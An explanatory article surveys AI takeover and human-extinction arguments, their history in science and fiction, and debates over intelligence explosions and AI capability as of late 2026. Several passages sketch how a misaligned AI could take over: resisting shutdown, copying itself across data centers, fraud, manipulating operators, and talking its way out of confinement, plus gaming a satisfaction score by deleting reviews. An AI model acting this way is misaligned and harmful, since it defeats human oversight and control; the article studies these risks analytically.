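# AI takeover and human extinction: the scenarios, the case for and against them, and why they are often dismissed as fiction

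## What is an AI takeover scenario?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future. A takeover scenario describes how that might happen. In some scenarios, AI systems follow a hidden plan, hack computers and suddenly try to seize power, all within days. In others, companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to machines over decades, with no clear moment when people lose control.

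Experts disagree sharply about the subject. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. Hinton and Bengio take the danger seriously, but LeCun has called it "preposterously ridiculous". The philosopher Adam Bales quotes LeCun's remark in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), but still examines the possibility.

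### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental work, including science, strategy and persuasion. A chess engine does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A system that made discoveries faster than the best laboratories and also negotiated better than the best diplomats would come much closer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can.

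An agent is a system that pursues goals over many steps by choosing its own actions. An agent told to arrange a trip to Lisbon, for example, can compare prices, fill in forms, change the dates if the flight has sold out, and pay, all without anyone approving each step. A chatbot asked for a good hotel there only writes a reply. An agent doesn't need feelings or awareness to do any of this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat.

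At the end of 2026, the leading AI systems work as agents on long tasks in software and research, and their developers use them to automate major parts of their own safety work. The Singapore Consensus reports that by July such systems had outperformed PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. It also reports that new models had increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. The leading systems do not yet outperform people at nearly all mental work.

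Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to raise the shop's customer-satisfaction score, and the agent does so by deleting bad reviews. The agent has followed the instruction without malfunction or malice, but the owner wanted customers to be more satisfied. Misalignment can also arise when the instruction is good, if a system learns in training to pursue a different goal that happened to earn the same approval.

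"Takeover" has narrower and wider uses. Bales uses it only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. Power here means roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, with money as the standard example. This definition fits a decisive takeover, a short and coordinated bid for control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route, in which voting and consumer choice have less and less influence over events as AI replaces human labor and thinking in the economy, culture and the state. This is a gradual takeover, with no single moment of seizure. Both routes count as takeovers if people cannot regain control.

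Governments and companies more often speak of "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs and 29 governments back, uses the phrase for situations in which regaining control of AI systems would be extremely costly or impossible. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on the subject rarely define "control". They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If automated trading and delivery systems interfered with each other so badly that a city could no longer count on its food supply, the residents would have lost control of something they care about, but no AI would have taken over.

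### Three endpoints

Whether an AI takeover happens is a separate question from what happens to people afterwards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes, or endpoints.

Extinction is the death of every human being. An engineered plague that killed all but a few million people would be the worst disaster in history, but it would not be extinction. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the ability to rebuild a viable civilization. A collapse is reversible if society eventually recovers, even if that takes five centuries, and recovery does not have to bring back today's institutions or technology.

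Permanent disempowerment means that people stay alive but lose for good any real say over the future. They may be numerous, healthy and rich. For example, AI systems might run the economy, draft the laws and command the armies, while parliaments still meet but no vote changes anything important. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to take back anything they have delegated. A city that lets software run its traffic lights doesn't meet this condition, because it can take the job back.

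The outcomes need separate treatment because evidence for one is not evidence for another. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why populations that live far apart, and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, would all die, and why every attempt to intervene or adapt would fail. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment can skip that, but must explain why billions of living people could never reverse their situation. Sienicki and Sienicki also show that a count of the dead can miss part of the risk. Let C stand for an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and E for the event that humanity reaches at least one of the three endpoints. Then

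P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

where Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once the catastrophe has happened. Take some made-up numbers: if the catastrophe has a 10 percent chance and humanity would avoid every endpoint nine times out of ten, the first term comes to 1 percent. The last term covers futures with no catastrophe at all, such as a peaceful slide into permanent disempowerment. The formula is bookkeeping and yields no estimate of its own, but it makes clear that someone who studies only disasters has silently set the last term to zero.

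Bales divides disempowerment into three kinds. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Under incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get food and shelter, form friendships and build decent lives. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. A comfortable population could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Lasting disenfranchisement comes closest to the endpoint of permanent disempowerment. Bales adds that disenfranchisement could make extinction more likely, because people who care whether humanity continues now make many of the decisions, and that safeguard would be lost.

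Writers often call such outcomes "existential risks", but they disagree about which outcomes count. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne include extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political control but allow people considerable freedom in their personal lives. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, that world would count as permanent disempowerment if humanity had irreversibly lost all meaningful influence over its direction. Because definitions differ, two people can give quite different odds of "doom" while expecting the same things to happen.

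### The argument in two premises

Cappelen and colleagues reduce the case for the danger to its barest form:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks humanity will survive has to doubt at least one of them. We can call them the capability premise and the destruction premise. "Extremely powerful" means having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. "Destroy" has the loose sense described above and does not require that everyone die. Cappelen and colleagues have a period of a few thousand years in mind, so evidence that progress will be slow for the next thirty years counts for little against the capability premise.

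The capability premise makes at least two claims: that no scientific barrier stops the progress of AI, and that humanity does not collectively decide to stop it. It does not strictly require superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of systems of roughly human ability might be dangerous enough if they were in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy. The best-known doubters dispute the first claim. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, holds that just making these models larger will not give them the ability to plan. Someone who expects a worldwide ban on AI rejects the second claim, but might fully agree with the pessimists about the technology.

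The destruction premise requires much more. Powerful systems must pursue goals that conflict with human interests, act on that conflict, and win because people fail to notice in time or fail to stop them. The result must also be destruction rather than a milder loss of standing. Defenders of the premise rely on the orthogonality thesis (almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal) and on instrumental convergence (many different goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI systems whose goals are not aligned with human interests may prefer a world in which they are fully in control. It adds that people might not catch the problem, because developers have so far relied on human evaluators to spot and penalize bad behavior, and that method stops working once systems act in ways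 the evaluators cannot understand.

Bales thinks the last part of this chain has had too little attention. Many writers have tried to show that AI systems might acquire vast power, but they have written comparatively little about why people would lose theirs as a result. He finds several ways this could happen. But he concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require AI to have extremely strong kinds of power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

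Other authors divide the argument into more premises. Leonard Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* argues that AI will disempower humanity by 2100. It states as an explicit premise that misaligned AI will try to do this because disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals. Disempowerment is an easier conclusion to support than extinction. The longer list of premises also makes the argument easier to attack, which is a merit because critics can identify exactly which step fails.

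The main camps in the debate differ largely in which of the two premises they accept. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) identifies three camps. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to automate a great deal of work without overturning civilization, so they reject the capability premise. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" accept that premise but reject the destruction premise, because they expect the operators of a superintelligence to keep it under control. They also expect the first country or company to build one to be able to overpower all its rivals. Only adherents of the "extinction doctrine", which covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, accept both premises. The paper acknowledges that the boundaries between the doctrines are blurry and that many experts hedge.

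*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic, and compared opposing lines of reasoning pair by pair. On average, 40 percent of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about present facts and 11 percent about values. LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, whom the study compares directly, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how gradually capability will arrive and whether anyone could recover from a failure. In one prominent line of optimistic reasoning, ten speakers doubted the capability premise on the grounds that no credible near-term path leads to superintelligence. In another, speakers doubted the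 destruction premise on the grounds that people design AI, whereas evolution shaped animals, so AI lacks the drives that would motivate it to do harm. The sample is one host's choice of guests, and the method captures only the reasons they gave or plainly implied.

### Scenario, argument and forecast

A scenario is one imagined course of events. For example, an AI system that manages a cloud company's servers might copy itself to other data centers, earn money by fraud, and hire people who never learn whom they work for. An argument gives reasons that apply to many scenarios. A forecast attaches a probability to an outcome, such as a 5 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100.

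The server story fails if any one step fails, for example if the company's accountants notice the traffic. The two-premise argument would still stand, because Cappelen and colleagues deliberately leave open whether weapons, a virus, economic displacement or something else does the damage. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to name any of the moves that will beat him, though the comparison is limited because the world lacks the fixed rules of chess. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the counterargument that there are many forms of power, and an advantage in competence may not outweigh all the others.

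Detail can also make a story less probable, even as it makes it more vivid, because every added event is one more thing that has to happen. The complaint that AI takeover is science fiction usually targets a scenario, and it can be a fair criticism of the scenario without refuting the underlying argument. Sienicki and Sienicki argue against the pessimists that evidence for one step of a pathway does not support the whole pathway, and that nobody should mistake scenarios for established forecasts. Adding arguments also helps less than it seems to. AI Impacts warns that its ten arguments often describe the same disaster in different concepts, so they are not ten independent reasons for alarm.

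People can make a forecast from uncertain premises by multiplying their probabilities. Someone who gives the capability premise an 80 percent chance, and thinks powerful AI would then have a 25 percent chance of destroying humanity, arrives at 20 percent. People in the field use P(doom) to mean a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. AI Impacts reports that median estimates of extinction or similar disempowerment among AI researchers, forecasters and other relevant groups frequently fall between 0.4 and 5 percent. To its knowledge, none of these groups has demonstrated skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

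## Did the idea come from science or from fiction?

The idea that machines might displace people is older than the computer, and it came from both science and fiction. A satirist derived it from Darwin's biology in 1863. Playwrights and novelists turned it into stories about machines rebelling, and in the 1950s mathematicians familiar with early computers began to give technical reasons for taking it seriously. Several of these mathematicians cited the stories, and later novelists based plots on their arguments.

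### Butler's joke about Darwin

*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about machine evolution, recounts that Samuel Butler, an Englishman who later became a novelist, emigrated to New Zealand and soon obtained a copy of *On the Origin of Species*. On June 13, 1863, a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, after plants and animals. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. His example was the pocket watch, a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to become for machines what intellect has been for humans. He predicted that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves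 the inferior race."

Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, not that they would go extinct. He thought they would probably live better than in their "present wild state". The machines would treat people kindly because they needed people to feed them, repair them and build their young. In today's terms, he described a gradual takeover that ends in permanent disempowerment. He also saw that this protection might fail, since machines were already helping to make other machines. He wanted every machine destroyed immediately, and took any objection that this was impossible as proof that people were already slaves.

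Butler expanded the letter into three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed its advanced machinery for fear of what it might become. Some critics thought he was mocking Darwin, so in May 1872 Butler wrote to Darwin that the theory was "obviously absurd" and that he had first developed it "for mere fun". He had wanted to show how easily a clever writer can make an absurd proposition plausible, and his hidden target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*, an eighteenth-century defense of Christianity. Butler had a motive to play the idea down, since he feared he had offended Darwin. Still, he presented the argument as an example of bad reasoning, which makes him awkward to cite as a prophet, and his conclusion needs better support than an analogy with animals.

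### Rebels and servants

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labor. A factory makes his robots out of artificial flesh, rather than metal, to do human work. They revolt and kill everyone but one man, but by then the recipe for making new robots has burned, so they face extinction too. Unlike Butler, who had imagined a slow and comfortable decline, Čapek wrote about an uprising of workers with a grievance, and many later stories copied him.

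Isaac Asimov grew tired of that plot. He called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex" and wrote about robots as engineered products with built-in safeguards. His Three Laws of Robotics, which he spelled out in 1942, require a robot to keep people from harm, to obey them unless that would cause harm, and to protect itself unless either duty forbids it. But machines still take over in his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). The Machines that manage the world economy quietly sideline their human opponents because they have concluded that humanity is safer that way. One character finds this horrible, and another suggests it may be wonderful.

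In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots have orders to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm, so they interfere in every part of life and lobotomize anyone who resists. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments that AI could be catastrophic, lists the story as an early case of machines that follow a stated goal with results their designers never wanted. The modern takeover argument draws more on this plot than on that of Čapek's *R.U.R.*, because it doesn't depend on the machines resenting anyone.

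### The mathematicians

Alan Turing, the codebreaker and computing pioneer, raised the danger in two talks in 1951. In the BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* he asked where machines more intelligent than people would leave humanity. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought they would feel humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake people, but thought the danger from machines was much closer. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote", and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

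He also answered the objection that a computer only does what people order it to do. He agreed that this is true, but said the people who give the orders need not know what will follow from them, just as someone who plants a seed need not understand how it germinates.

In the other talk, Turing expected machines to outstrip human powers soon after they began to think, and eventually "to take control" in the way Butler had described in *Erewhon*. He openly borrowed this outcome from a satire, but his reasons for expecting it were different: the machines would learn, would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. *Irony with a Point*, a study of how Turing spoke about intelligent machines, points out that he dwelt on intellectuals who would be afraid of losing their jobs. It would be a mistake to read the passage as a sober forecast.

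Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took the idea seriously. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that people dismissed Butler's prediction because they assumed a machine can only produce what someone has put into it. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from the record of its past games and, after ten to twenty hours of playing and training, could beat the person who had programmed it.

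Wiener thought the danger lay in speed. If a machine acts faster than its operators can understand it, they may not know that they should switch it off until the damage is done. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity could go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight nuclear war from war games could win on points and still leave its own country destroyed. Wiener also cited tales in which magic carries out a request literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener advised people to be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

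The tales illustrate Wiener's point, but the evidence for it comes from the checkers program. The program showed that a machine can surpass its maker at a task, which is far from showing that a machine could gain power over people. Wiener himself thought the brain would remain superior at some level of reasoning for a long time.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on the German codes, supplied the mechanism that later writers relied on most. He proposed that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser finds the idea in a 1959 paper in which Good wrote that the result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race". Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, improving it to the level of a "baby Newton", and then asking it to design its successor. His best-known version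 appeared in 1965. flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces a passage in which Good found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction, and added that "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

Good's own account, however, points to his technical work rather than to novels. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good said in a 1996 interview that his work on artificial neural networks had moved him to write the paper. IBM had asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early network that learned to recognize simple patterns. Barrat also found that Good had changed his mind about the outcome. The 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction",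 because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

### Where the two lines crossed

Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the film in which the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spaceship's crew. Virginia Tech, where Good taught, describes him as a consultant to Kubrick, and The Guardian's obituary of Good (2009) reports that Kubrick called on him. Neither source describes his advice. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, quoted in the IEEE Computer Society's biography of Good, credits Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with showing how artificial brains could grow through learning.

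Minsky gave a fuller account of his own part in an interview for Web of Stories, *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*. He recalled that Kubrick first came to ask about computer graphics and told him little about the plot. Kubrick also asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected them to have good voices but doubted that they would understand very well what they were saying. On this evidence, the scientists helped make HAL believable, but there is no sign that they proposed the murders.

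The plot of Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), is much closer to the researchers' concerns. The United States hands its nuclear weapons to a computer, which joins with its Soviet counterpart and seizes control of the world to carry out its instruction to prevent war. Muehlhauser pairs the novel with a nonfiction argument that a writer named Cade made the same year. Cade argued that a government that built such a machine would get poor advice if it restricted the machine's information, and would in effect surrender the country to the machine's judgment if it did not. Cade expected rivalry between nations to push them into surrendering to the machines' judgment.

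Some ideas seem to have first appeared in print as fiction. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program spreads by hacking computers, improves its own intelligence, gathers resources and fakes its death so that it can grow in secret. Muehlhauser sees in the plot several ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed decades later. The match is striking, but Muehlhauser describes the novel in Bostrom's vocabulary, which makes it look more like a theory than it probably did in 1977.

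Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and also won major prizes for his science fiction. In a 1983 essay he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, after which the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". He called this point a singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he credited Good and the mathematician John von Neumann as forerunners, and argued that nobody could keep a superintelligence locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given years of their own time, they would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that led to their freedom. A year earlier he had published *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a novel in which researchers wake a hostile superintelligence.

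In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), a skeptic about superintelligence, calls Vinge's 1983 essay the true origin of the extinction warning. But the warning is at least 24 years older, since Good wrote of extermination in 1959. The lines Klainerman quotes from the essay are about a future people cannot understand, and do not mention extinction.

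In the 1990s much of the discussion moved to the extropians mailing list, an online forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Muehlhauser reports that its members proposed many ideas that Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, later developed in public. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was a book-length attempt to work out what goals a superhuman AI should have. In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, he warned readers not to picture such a system as a person, and argued that it could kill people without hating them if it had another use for their atoms. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument from instrumental convergence to a wide readership, though it too opens with fiction, a fable about sparrows who set out to find an owl's egg before they have worked out how to tame an owl.

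### The film plot and the argued scenario

Most people know the idea from *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999). In *The Terminator*, a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with humanoid machines. In *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity and keep the minds busy in a simulation, which makes little sense as engineering because a body gives back less energy than its food contains. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, complained that critics often attack such plots as though researchers had proposed them, when nearly all serious writers on the subject reject the robot uprising. The differences are large:

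| | Typical film plot | Scenario researchers argue for |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Hatred or revenge | Indifference: people stand in the way of some other goal |
| Form | Armed robots | Software that works through networks, money and human helpers |
| Length of the conflict | Years of open war | Perhaps days in a decisive takeover; decades without a war in a gradual one |
| Who wins | People, usually a small band of heroes | The AI systems, for good |
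| Consciousness | The machine wakes up and turns on its makers | Not needed for the danger |

Eden's contrast between malevolent film machines and indifferent real ones is a little too simple. HAL kills because it believes that the crew's plan to disconnect it endangers the mission, and Colossus is carrying out its orders. Even Skynet, according to the 1991 sequel, attacks when its frightened operators try to switch it off. Researchers also expect a system to resist being switched off if a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal. The *Terminator* films differ from the researchers' account in that Skynet turns dangerous at the moment it becomes self-aware, and the films never explain why self-awareness should have that effect.

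The off switch also shows why researchers give robots a smaller part. Good returned to the problem in 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. He described a machine that would start with persuasion and use robots only after that had succeeded. It could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots to make sure that nobody switched it off. After that it could have its remaining opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

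Films usually show a long conflict that humans win, because the audience needs a contest it can follow, with machines strong enough to frighten people and weak enough to lose. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* is an exception, since it ends with the computer in charge. Bostrom has used the term "good-story bias" for the way dull or sudden disasters seem less likely than they are because people don't see them in films. A system that had outplanned everyone might win before people knew there was a fight, although whether any AI could gain so large an advantage is one of the main points in dispute. A gradual takeover is even harder to film because it may involve no battle at all, and Butler's letter of 1863 is a better guide to it than most films.

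Machines would not need to be conscious to take over, contrary to what the films suggest, but Good thought consciousness mattered to the value of what came afterwards. He wrote in 1970 that if unconscious machines replaced humanity, their society might carry on in complex ways but would be pointless, because "there would be no one there to be interested". He gave such a world a value of zero, and ranked it above human societies in which most people live in misery while a few live in luxury.

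## Can machines become powerful enough?

The capability premise is that AI systems will become powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival. This could happen through decades of ordinary progress, or much faster if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, the route described in I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Some of the best objections to superintelligence apply only to the faster route.

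### Good's feedback loop

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at all intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord illustrates this loop with a toy model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985.

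In one model, AI programs do all the research needed to make computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of speed takes them two years. They now work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, the model gives infinite speed after four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. The infinite result only shows that, by then, some factor the model leaves out must have become dominant.

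In the model, every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling instead took three times as much research as the one before, each would take one and a half times as long as the last, because the programs would only be twice as fast.

| | Same research for each doubling | Three times as much research each time |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second doubling | 1 year | 3 years |
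| Third doubling | 6 months | 4.5 years |
| Fourth doubling | 3 months | 6.75 years |
| Total for a sixteenfold gain | 3.75 years | 16.25 years |

The tipping point is a factor of two. If the research needed for a doubling grows by less than that each time, the loop speeds up. If it grows by more, the loop slows down. At exactly two, doublings arrive at regular intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth. Economists often express the same idea as

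dA/dt = k × A^r

where A is the ability of the AI systems, k is a constant and r measures how strongly present ability feeds further gains. Growth runs to infinity in a finite time if r is above 1, is exponential if r equals 1, and is slower than exponential if r is below 1. The two columns of the table correspond to an r of 2 and an r of about 0.4. Ord warns that measuring returns over a limited period cannot show whether a process will explode.

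Growth in the right-hand column slows but never stops. It would level off if the gain from each round shrank fast enough. A system that starts at 100 and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, will never pass 200, however quickly the rounds follow each other. Ord lists several limits that could have this effect, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. He thinks an explosion might stall well below the limits of intelligence itself.

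Ord also argues that earlier models left out how long each round of the loop takes. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. If every round takes at least some minimum time, ability cannot reach infinity by any fixed date, however much each round adds. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while machines replaced human researchers, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally flatten. Growth without a singularity should still concern anyone worried about a takeover, because a system that doubled its ability every month would improve about four-thousandfold in a year.

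### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then quickly go far beyond it. Advocates of the hypothesis typically imagine a machine hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than a person, and some expect it very soon after the self-improvement loop starts. In one model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers such growth so unusual that its defenders need very strong evidence, and he doesn't think they have it.

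One reason is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but only by adding money and people, because the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad expects AI researchers to meet the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them. He is probably right, but chipmakers had to hire their extra researchers, whereas in Solomonoff's loop every doubling supplies more research labor without anyone being hired. The outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than that labor grows.

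Bottlenecks are harder to overcome. If engineers could make nine tenths of a process instantaneous but could not speed up the last tenth, the whole process would become only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten atoms across. These constraints would slow an intelligence explosion that relied on better chips much more than one that relied on better software for existing chips.

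Thorstad also points out that inputs have grown much faster than results. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only a linear rise in ratings. The chess example is weaker than it looks because, as Ord notes, ratings are logarithmic, so a fixed number of extra points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor. Linear progress in ratings is therefore exponential progress in odds, and there is no more reason to measure intelligence on one scale than on the other.

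The philosopher David Chalmers defends the intelligence explosion by arguing that small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person of his time designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. To show how badly early growth can mislead, he cites a 1960 model in which world population becomes infinite by 2026.

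Thorstad's case makes Bostrom's eighteen months hard to believe, but it weakens the capability premise much less. He calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow to count as an explosion. But the premise covers thousands of years, and twenty years is very short on that scale. The premise also does not require superintelligence, and Thorstad's argument allows for millions of systems of roughly human ability.

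### Where capability stands in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standardized tests, into one scale for comparing models over time. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a data insight Epoch published in September 2026. Its November 11 newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of that trend. The index shows fast progress with no sign of a plateau, but it cannot show whether an intelligence explosion has begun because, as with chess ratings, the same progress could look linear on one scale and exponential on another.

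The results in mathematics are easier to interpret, because the problems are old and a proof is either right or wrong. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Klainerman reports that the work used as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI released hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts on October 6, and in November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people have already worked out.

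Klainerman still denies that such proofs put machines on the way to superintelligence. He thinks the creative core of mathematics is inventing concepts. Niels Abel proved that no general formula like the quadratic formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians have largely forgotten his original proof, but they remember Évariste Galois, whose theory explained why no such formula exists and transformed algebra. Klainerman asks what score a machine could optimize to discover calculus or quantum mechanics.

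The October release already weakens this distinction somewhat. It included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A new construction is a smaller advance than a new theory such as Galois's, so Klainerman's point still holds, but more narrowly.

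The most important number for the feedback loop would be the share of AI research that AI does itself, but that share is hard to define. Ord mentions systems that have found better training methods, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, helped to write the code for new models and run experiments to improve them. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. But writing code is only part of research. Someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and what their results mean, and there is no obvious way to compare an hour of that work with a thousand lines of code.

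Klainerman argues that improving components under human direction is very different from self-sustaining improvement. He compares the problem to making life in the laboratory, where chemists have produced many of the parts but not a working cell. But people could help run Good's loop, which weakens the comparison. Ord counts the loop as recursive self-improvement even when people still do almost all the work, and an AI laboratory could make progress much faster than before even if its staff had to keep a partly automated loop running.

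Ordinary office work shows a larger gap between test scores and usefulness. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee. These results cover one organization's work, graded by its own staff. Still, they fit Hong and colleagues' explanation of the gap, which is that benchmarks favor easily graded tasks and developers sometimes train their models for the test.

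### The dispute of autumn 2026

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, rejects the idea that the systems OpenAI and Anthropic are building can become powerful enough to take over. He says that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that many key technical innovations are still missing. He thinks that larger language models won't be nearly enough, and that the companies avoid the difficulty by claiming their models will work out the rest themselves. He calls this claim a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

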